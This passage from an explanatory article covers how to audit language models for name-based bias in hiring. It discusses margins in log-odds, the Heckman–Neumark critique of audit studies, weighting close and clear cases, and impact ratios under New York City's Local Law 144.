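Names seem to have changed almost no yes-or-no hiring decisions. The models shortlisted 56% of applications, and the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 percentage points, with a narrow interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Each group received 600 decisions, and one changed answer among them would produce almost exactly those numbers.

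But those 600 decisions came from only 12 profiles and five models, or 60 combinations. If the models' log-odds of yes were spread evenly between −4 and +4, a push of 0.5 would flip about four of the 60, and a push of 0.1 would probably flip one or none. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong push but little evidence against a weak one.

Vohra and Ravikiran also nearly mistook a flaw in their test for bias. When they reworded the instructions, Black names seemed to score 0.32 lower. But in that part of the experiment, the Black names were on weaker applications, with baseline ratings averaging 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the white names. The penalty disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

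### Scores, yes-or-no decisions and rankings

A yes-or-no decision can also stay the same when a résumé changes in ways that ought to matter. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, used a method like Castleman and colleagues' to make 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, and asked four models to judge them in six formats. The table shows the share of jobs for which a model's judgment moved in the right direction when the researchers removed three required qualifications or added three preferred ones.

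| Model | Removed: yes or no | Removed: score | Added: yes or no | Added: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 93% | 14% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's base résumé an average score of 72 out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three additional ones, but the model shortlisted all three versions every time. All three scores were above about 53, the point at which Roy and colleagues estimated that the model's answers usually changed from no to yes. Changing the name on this résumé probably wouldn't change the decision, since removing three required qualifications didn't.

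*Beyond the Name* (2026) had the same problem with résumés without names that still contained other hints of ethnicity. Most models shortlisted every candidate, so their decisions couldn't differ between groups. Judging by the scores, any common effect of ethnicity was below 0.13 points out of 100.

A model's scores reveal more than its decisions, but only if the scores are stable. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) added names or stated demographic details to 572 CVs and compared the scores, ranks and top-five shortlists. On a 100-point scale, the decision model Jev scored CVs with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names. Compared with CVs with white names, it scored those with Black names 0.24 points higher, Hispanic names 0.18 higher and Asian names 0.11 lower. All four differences were statistically significant.

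OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also scored women's names higher, by 0.23 points, but that difference wasn't significant. When Luna scored the same CV repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4.11, compared with 0.50 for Jev. Neither Luna nor GPT-6.1 Sol showed a significant effect of names on scores or ranks, though random variation may have hidden one.

A small difference in score can decide whether a candidate near the cut-off makes a shortlist. The researchers tested two men's names and two women's names on each of 55 candidates in Jev's top five. Jev dropped the candidate in 9 of 110 cases (8.2%) after they added a man's name and in 3 of 110 (2.7%) after they added a woman's, a difference that could easily be chance.

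For Luna, adding a name removed between 34% and 44% of the top-five candidates, depending on the group. But 30% of the shortlist also changed when Luna simply scored everyone again. (The comparison is rough, because a rerun changes every candidate's score and the name test changes only one.)

The order of the résumés also affects how models rank them. In Roy and colleagues' study, four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and the strongest of four most often when it came last. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, résumés had an advantage when they came first.

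### Which groups the models favour

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on yes-or-no decisions about calling back candidates for entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The table shows six of the models. A positive gap means more callbacks for white names.

| Model | Callback rate | Gap in percentage points | Pairs with different decisions |
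|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 (not significant) | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (2025) | 13% | −0.16 (not significant) | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that favoured white names. The 13 later models either favoured Black names or showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

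Llama-3.1-8B has the largest gap in the table, but GPT-3.5 Turbo, which called back nearly everyone, has a larger gap in log-odds. Calculated from the overall callback rates, the log-odds gap is about 0.26 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.12 for Llama.

The last column is a poor measure of racial bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave different decisions on twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they split almost evenly, with 1,382 favouring the white name and 1,421 the Black one. A constant bias toward one race would change decisions in only one direction, so most of these differences must have come from something else, such as the particular names or random variation in the answers.

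The direction can also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate a salary for 2,484 candidates, each presented as a man and as a woman. Every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1% to 3%. But in Gao and colleagues' test, one of these models, GPT-4o-mini, called back women more often than men, by 1.85 points.

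The two studies used different cues, though. Keita and colleagues' versions also differed in wording, describing men as "technical" and women as "understanding", for example. When the researchers kept the wording the same for a sample of 300 résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter. The effect was detectable in only one of the four when the models acted as a senior expert.

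Removing names doesn't necessarily remove the bias, and the remaining bias can favour different groups. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) varied the languages, hobbies and volunteer work on nameless résumés from Singapore. The 18 models tended to favour details associated with Chinese and white men, both when comparing candidates directly and when scoring them one at a time. In Castleman and colleagues' study, by contrast, models that had to choose between equal candidates picked white men least often.

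In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, and it shrank almost to zero in two models when they could reason before answering.

### Middling candidates

None of these studies shows that names have a larger effect on middling candidates than on strong or weak ones. Gao and colleagues didn't compare the effect across levels of quality. Vohra and Ravikiran used applications at four levels of quality but didn't report the effect of names at each level. Roy and colleagues tested American names on the base résumés and again after removing three required qualifications, but didn't compare the size of the effect between the two versions. They found 29 significant differences between groups in Nemotron-3-Ultra's scores and none in the other three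 models' scores.

One of those differences shows why a score gap may not affect a decision. Nemotron gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Its estimated threshold for shortlisting was 56, so the model would usually shortlist the surgeon with either set of names. But the seven-point gap could decide who comes first in a ranking.

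Roy and colleagues also describe cases where a name seemed to matter only after a résumé was weakened. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" the same score of 85 on a complete IT résumé. After the researchers removed two qualifications, Nadar's score fell to 55 and Duraisamy's to 78. The model's estimated threshold was 73, so the two candidates would probably have received different decisions.

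Across all the names, scores did not differ significantly by caste. The Nadar example looks like caste bias because the surname is associated with India's constitutionally protected castes and tribes, but the researchers picked such examples from 80 names on each résumé after seeing the scores. Choosing pairs that started equal and then moved apart guarantees a larger gap on the weaker résumé. In another example, Nemotron favoured the surname associated with a protected group, by 78 to 55.

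Vohra and Ravikiran's ratings would allow a better test, because every profile appeared under all 40 names. But a middling candidate isn't always a close case. On a scale from 1 to 5, a name is more likely to change the rating of a strong candidate who falls between 4 and 5 than that of a middling one the model firmly rates 3.

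## How an audit should sample easy and hard cases

Most of the résumé studies report one average effect of a name, and that average depends on which résumés the researchers chose. To see how, sort an audit's cases into bands with similar margins. Write w for the share of cases in a band, and e for the amount by which the cue changes the probability of a yes there. Then

average effect = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

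The model determines each e, but the auditor determines each w by deciding which cases to test.

Suppose a name adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a yes in every case, and four auditors test the same model on different cases.

| Cases in the audit | Average effect of the name, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All at 98.2% yes | 0.7 |
| All at 88% yes | 4.3 |
| All at 50% yes | 12.2 |
| 10% at 50%, 30% at 88%, 60% at 98.2% | 2.9 |

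The first auditor would probably report that names hardly matter and the third would report a serious bias, although both measured the model correctly. In the mixed audit, the balanced cases make up a tenth of the sample but account for 42% of the average effect.

Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. If a second model had a push of 2 and the auditor tested it only on cases at 98.2%, the average effect would be 1.6 points. The second model would look fairer than the first did on the mixed cases, even though names push it four times as hard.

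### Weak and strong résumés in audits of employers

Economists faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, after researchers sent pairs of trained applicants, one Black and one white, to apply for the same jobs. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reviewed such audits in Chicago, Washington and Denver and saw "only a slight preference for whites over minorities". In Washington, employers treated both applicants alike in 75% of 241 pairs.

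But in 141 of those pairs neither applicant got the job, which tells us little about whom the employer preferred. In the other 100, both applicants got an offer 40 times, the white applicant alone 46 times and the Black applicant alone 14 times. That is not a slight preference. (The split was 19 to 9 in Chicago, and 7 to 12 in Denver, where Black applicants did better.)

Heckman's deeper objection, which he first made with Siegelman in 1993, applies even when the two applications are identical. Applications leave out qualities that employers care about, such as reliability, so employers have to guess at them. Suppose they expect the same average reliability from both groups but think it varies more in one. A candidate with a weak résumé is worth hiring only if they are unusually reliable, and the more varied group has more people like that. It also has more people who are so unreliable that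 they would be bad hires even with a strong résumé. An employer who applies one standard to everyone will therefore seem to favour the more varied group when the résumés are weak and the other group when they are strong.

In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark simulated this with hidden qualities whose variance was 2.25 among white applicants and 1 among Black applicants. The table applies those figures to four levels of résumé quality, where 0 is the hiring threshold. The last column adds a real penalty of 0.5 for being Black.

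| Résumé quality | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired, no penalty | Black applicants hired, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 25.2% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 84.1% | 93.3% | 84.1% |

Without the penalty, the employer appears to discriminate against Black applicants by nine points at the lowest quality, and in their favour by nine points at a quality of 1. With the penalty, the gap is nearly 19 points at the lowest quality and zero at the highest. The choice of résumé can thus create the appearance of discrimination or hide actual discrimination.

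A constant push couldn't reverse direction like this. When a group's hidden qualities vary more, its chance of being hired rises less steeply with résumé quality, so the groups differ in slope as well as in threshold. Researchers can't easily tell which way their own audit is biased, because they don't know which group employers consider more varied or how their résumés compare with those of real applicants. They also have reason to avoid very weak résumés, which get few replies, and very strong ones, which may look overqualified.

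Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality and compare how much each group gains from the better ones. In the table, as quality rises from −1 to 1, the hiring rate on the bell-curve scale, z, rises from −0.67 to 0.67 for white applicants and from −1.5 to 0.5 for penalised Black applicants. The Black applicants gain 1.5 times as much, so their hidden qualities must vary only two-thirds as much. A straight line through each group's two points shows that white applicants have an even chance of being hired at a quality of 0 and Black applicants at 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5.

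The method assumes that a credential is worth the same to employers regardless of who holds it. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones. Neumark attributes the smaller gain to a wider spread of hidden qualities among Black applicants. If the method's assumption holds, the overall gap of 3.0 points understates the discrimination, and the corrected estimates range from 5.4 to 8.6 points. But the standard errors of these estimates are about 4 points, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

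Employers who stopped reading at a Black-sounding name would also have given those applicants less credit for better résumés. Neumark checked whether all the credentials lost value in the same proportion, as a difference in spread would predict, and the data were consistent with this. But a recruiter who skims the whole résumé would also discount every credential in roughly the same proportion.

Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, counted more than 80 field experiments since 2000 and found ten with the data needed for the correction. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after the correction, but seven of the 13 labour-market estimates were not robust to it. The table gives five of those 13 estimates, and a negative gap means fewer callbacks for the first group named.

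| Comparison | Gap before, in points | Gap after, in points | Spread of hidden qualities, first group relative to second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern and Swedish names, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 |
| Chinese and English names, Canada | −5.3 | −13.1 | 1.46 |
| Pakistani and English names, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 (not significant) | 0.97 |
| Turkish and native names, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 (not significant) | 0.49 |
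| Malay and Chinese applicants, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 |

Of the seven that failed, four changed sign. The other three stayed negative but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the Pakistani estimate barely moved. The Malaysian result requires employers to believe that hidden qualities vary nine times as much among Chinese applicants as among Malays. That is implausible and suggests that the method's assumption failed there. The reanalysis therefore shows that résumé quality can matter a great deal, but it does not show that half the measured discrimination was illusory. *Does the design of correspondence studies influence the measurement of discrimination?* (Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth, 2014) applied the correction to published studies and also found the problem relevant in practice.

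### Choosing and weighting the cases

An employer sees each fictitious résumé once, but an auditor can show a language model the same résumé at several levels of quality, under every name, as often as the budget allows. The auditor can then measure, rather than infer, how much a name shifts the judgment at each distance from the decision threshold. A workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Collect real cases of the kind that the model will judge, and estimate each margin without the cue. For names, this means hiding the name or averaging over many names. For the order of two answers, it means averaging the two orders.
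2. Sort the cases into bands, on both sides of the threshold, then measure the cue's effect with new runs so that luck in the sorting doesn't look like a shift.
3. Test a larger share of close cases than the model meets in use.
4. Keep enough clear cases to notice if the model gives way to the cue regardless of the evidence, as many assistants do in conversation.
5. Put every version of the cue on every case, in the format that the deployed system uses. Run some cases twice with no change, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
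6. For each band, report the average push, how much it varies between cases, and the flips in each direction.
7. Weight the bands by their shares in actual use to get the overall effect.

The fifth step needs extra care with rankings, because a candidate's rivals and place in the list also affect the result. Vohra and Ravikiran arranged their disguised rankings so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. An auditor should also plant biases of known size, as they did.

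Close cases deserve extra weight in the sample because clear ones provide little information about a cue's effect. An auditor who has only yes-or-no verdicts and wants to detect a push of 0.5 four times out of five needs about 250 verdicts under each version of the cue if the cases are at 50%, 730 if they are at 88%, and 4,600 if they are at 98.2%.

An audit should still include clear cases. The next table compares how a cue that favours "no" affects two invented models. The cue shifts Model A towards "no" by 0.5 in every case. It has no effect on Model B in 95.8% of cases and decides the answer in the other 4.2%, whatever the evidence.

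| Yes without the cue | Share of real cases | Model A: drop in points (push) | Model B: drop in points (push) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 12.2 (0.5) | 2.1 (0.08) |
| 88% | 30% | 6.3 (0.5) | 3.7 (0.31) |
| 98.2% | 60% | 1.1 (0.5) | 4.1 (1.23) |
| All real cases | 100% | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Model B would look almost unbiased in an audit of only close cases, and more biased than Model A in an audit of only clear cases. On the real mix of cases, the two models are equally biased on average. They would still need different remedies, because sending close cases to a person would remove much of Model A's bias but hardly any of Model B's.

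An auditor doesn't need many clear cases to detect compliance if it is common. If a model follows a cue in 10% of clear cases, an auditor who tests 50 of them has only a 0.5% chance of seeing no effect. Ruling out rare compliance takes many more cases, since a model that complies about 1% of the time could still show no flips in 300 clear cases.

Reweighting also limits how heavily an auditor should favour close cases. If 60% of the first model's test cases are at 50%, 30% at 88% and 10% at 98.2%, its push of 0.5 toward yes produces a raw average shift of 8.7 points. Weighting the bands by their real shares lowers this to the correct 2.9, but each clear case then counts 36 times as much as each balanced one. If the sample contains 100 clear cases, a single chance flip among them moves the final figure by 0.6 points.

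A standard compromise is to sample each band in proportion to its real share multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Here, about 24% of the sample would be balanced cases, 42% cases at 88%, and 34% clear cases. This mix gives the most precise overall average for a fixed number of verdicts. An auditor who mainly wants to know whether the push is constant should test enough clear cases to measure the push there too, or read it from the model's probabilities.

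### When the model gives no probabilities, or reasons first

Without probabilities, the simplest substitute is to run each case repeatedly and count. A common estimate of the log-odds is

ln[(number of yes answers + ½) / (number of no answers + ½)]

Adding one half to each count keeps the estimated log-odds finite when all the answers agree. Twenty yes answers out of 20 give an estimate of 3.7, even if the model's true log-odds are 8. Repetition can therefore separate close cases from clear ones, but it can't show how the cue's push varies among the clearest cases.

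Some models give the same answer every time, so counting their verdicts over repeated runs is useless. An auditor can instead change the evidence in small steps until the verdict changes. For example, if the model stops shortlisting a candidate under one name when three qualifications are missing, but under another name when two are missing, the change of name has about the same effect as one qualification. This method borrows Neumark's idea of locating each group's threshold on a scale of quality. The measure is coarse and works only if the steps affect the model's judgment. Asking for a rating from 0 to 100 is quicker if the ratings are stable.

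If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the auditor has to repeat the whole run, including the reasoning, and count the verdicts, even if the model reports probabilities. By the time such a model states its verdict, the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability of "yes" is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose the model answers yes in 14 of 20 complete runs, with a final probability of 99.9% each time. The log-odds of yes for that case are about 0.8, the logarithm of 14/6, whereas calculating them from the 99.9% would give 6.9.

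That can take a lot of processor time. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues let the model Qwen3.5-9B reason, a typical decision took 8.3 seconds, compared with 0.017 seconds without reasoning. That one configuration used 83% of the 349 hours of processor time in their main audit, and they left both of their reasoning models out of the repeat runs. An audit can save time by giving every case five full runs and then concentrating further runs on the cases with split verdicts. Five identical answers don't prove that a case is clear, though, so some of the unanimous cases also need further runs.

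An auditor should sort and test the cases with the same reasoning setting that the employer or hospital will use, even if turning reasoning off would save time. The name effect that Vohra and Ravikiran found in ratings shrank when models could reason, and a case that looks close at first may be clear after some thought.

### Changes that a verdict hides

Where probabilities are available, they can reveal shifts that a count of flipped verdicts misses. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight decision models and five general vision-language models on tasks with images, such as spotting defects in products or judging whether a robot had succeeded. They changed one feature of each task at a time. The table covers only cases where the verdict stayed the same. It gives the average absolute change in the probability of the chosen answer and, in brackets, the share of cases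 in which that probability moved by at least ten points.

| Change to the task | Decision models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Different labels for the options | 2.9 points (7%) | 7.2 points (26%) |
| Different order of options | 5.1 points (16%) | 8.2 points (29%) |
| Someone's wrong opinion added | 8.9 points (32%) | 15.8 points (51%) |
| False description of the image added | 9.0 points (32%) | 11.0 points (39%) |

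Absolute differences can include noise, but most of the effect of the wrong opinions was to make the wrong answer they stated more likely. They raised that answer's probability by 7.5 points in the decision models and 14.3 points in the general ones.

Average shifts in probability still depend on the mix of cases, so they can't replace the push, which is measured in log-odds. A rise from 50% to 55% takes a push of 0.2, while a rise from 94% to 99% takes 1.8. Leaving out the cases that flipped also removes many of the largest shifts. The fairest comparison between models would use log-odds for all the cases in each band, including those that flipped.

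Overall accuracy can barely change even when many verdicts flip. Reordering the options changed 24% of the verdicts from Qwen3.8-27B, a general model, but lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points, because nearly as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. For the same reason, an audit that tests the effect of names should report how many flips favoured each group, not only the difference between those counts.

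### Impact ratios in New York City

The same bias can also look large or small depending on how the auditor reports it. Suppose two groups of applicants have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, but a biased model scores one group 0.1 standard deviations higher, and an employer selects everyone above a cut-off.

| Selected from the lower-scoring group | Selected from the higher-scoring group | Gap in points | Relative increase | Ratio of the two rates |
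|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91.6% | 1.6 | 2% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 54.0% | 4.0 | 8% | 0.93 |
| 10% | 11.9% | 1.9 | 19% | 0.84 |
| 1% | 1.3% | 0.3 | 30% | 0.77 |

The gap in percentage points is largest when the employer selects about half the applicants, but the relative advantage keeps growing as the employer becomes more selective. Someone who looks only at percentage points could dismiss the last row, where one group is 30% more likely to get the job.

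New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools and public disclosure of the results. The central figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often. The last column of the table shows this ratio. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, although the city's law sets no pass mark. In the table, the same shift of 0.1 standard deviations gives a ratio above 0.8 at a 50% cut-off and below 0.8 at 1%. With that shift, the ratio falls below 0.8 when the employer selects fewer than about 3% of the lower-scoring group.

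Under the city's rules, an audit of a tool that produces scores counts the share of each group that scores above the median. This amounts to testing every such tool at a cut-off of about 50%. With the shift in the table, the audit would give a ratio of about 0.92, even if the employer interviewed only the top 1% of scorers, where the ratio was 0.77. An auditor can avoid this by also reporting the ratio at the employer's actual cut-off.

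Impact ratios normally come from a tool's past decisions about real applicants, not from matched pairs. A low ratio may reflect differences between the applicants as well as bias in the tool, and a ratio of 1 doesn't rule out bias. Pooling different jobs can also hide bias. If a tool selects 10% of one group and 7% of another for sales jobs, and the reverse for office jobs, the combined ratio is 1 when each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, Dunham (2026) reports on a Stanford study that found hiring tools could pass audits while discriminating by race and role.

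Local Law 144, New York City's law on AI hiring tools, passed in December 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was still in effect in September 2026, when the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as the first law of its kind in the country. Its practical force is limited. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, the city's guidance doesn't require employers to act on an audit's findings, although a recent amendment on unequal effects to the state's human rights law may give them more reason to. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, partly because compliance reviews were inaccurate. A separate city law, New York City Council's *A Local Law to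 conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

### The real mix or a stress test

A good argument for the law's reliance on past decisions is that an audit should measure what happens to real people. A stress test full of near-ties can make a model look dangerous even if near-ties are rare in use. Artificial tests also create artificial behaviour, as when models tied every group of identical applications. Neumark and Rich add that a hiring experiment whose applications had the same mix of quality as those of real applicants would avoid the bias from unequal spread.

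An audit that matches the real mix of cases measures the gap that real applicants face, but it doesn't always show whether a penalty or a difference in spread caused that gap. For example, if résumé quality among real applicants averages −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the employer without a penalty in the earlier table would hire 29% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants, although both face the same standard.

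A larger drawback of auditing only the real mix is that the mix changes. In the earlier model with a push of 0.5, the name had an average effect of 2.9 points. Suppose the employer receives many more applications and makes the model stricter, lowering every candidate's log-odds by 4. The 60% of candidates who had a 98.2% chance now have a 50% chance, and the average effect of the name rises to 9.4 points, even though the model is no more biased and the applicants are no different. An auditor could have calculated this rise in advance from the push at each margin, but not from the old average alone.

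An overall average also understates how much the name affects an applicant whose case is close. That applicant faces a 12-point effect, which is no smaller because many others would have been shortlisted under any name.

A stronger audit measures the cue's effect in a stress test, then weights the results by how often easy and close cases occur in practice. The close cases should come from real files wherever possible. A résumé that an experimenter has weakened by deleting qualifications is close because it lacks evidence, while a real one may be close because its evidence conflicts. Using altered résumés to estimate the effect on real ones assumes that the cue affects both equally. To check the weighted estimate, auditors can change only the cue in a random sample of live decisions. If the average effect in that sample differs from the estimate by more than chance would explain, either the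 weights are out of date or the test cases don't behave like the real ones.
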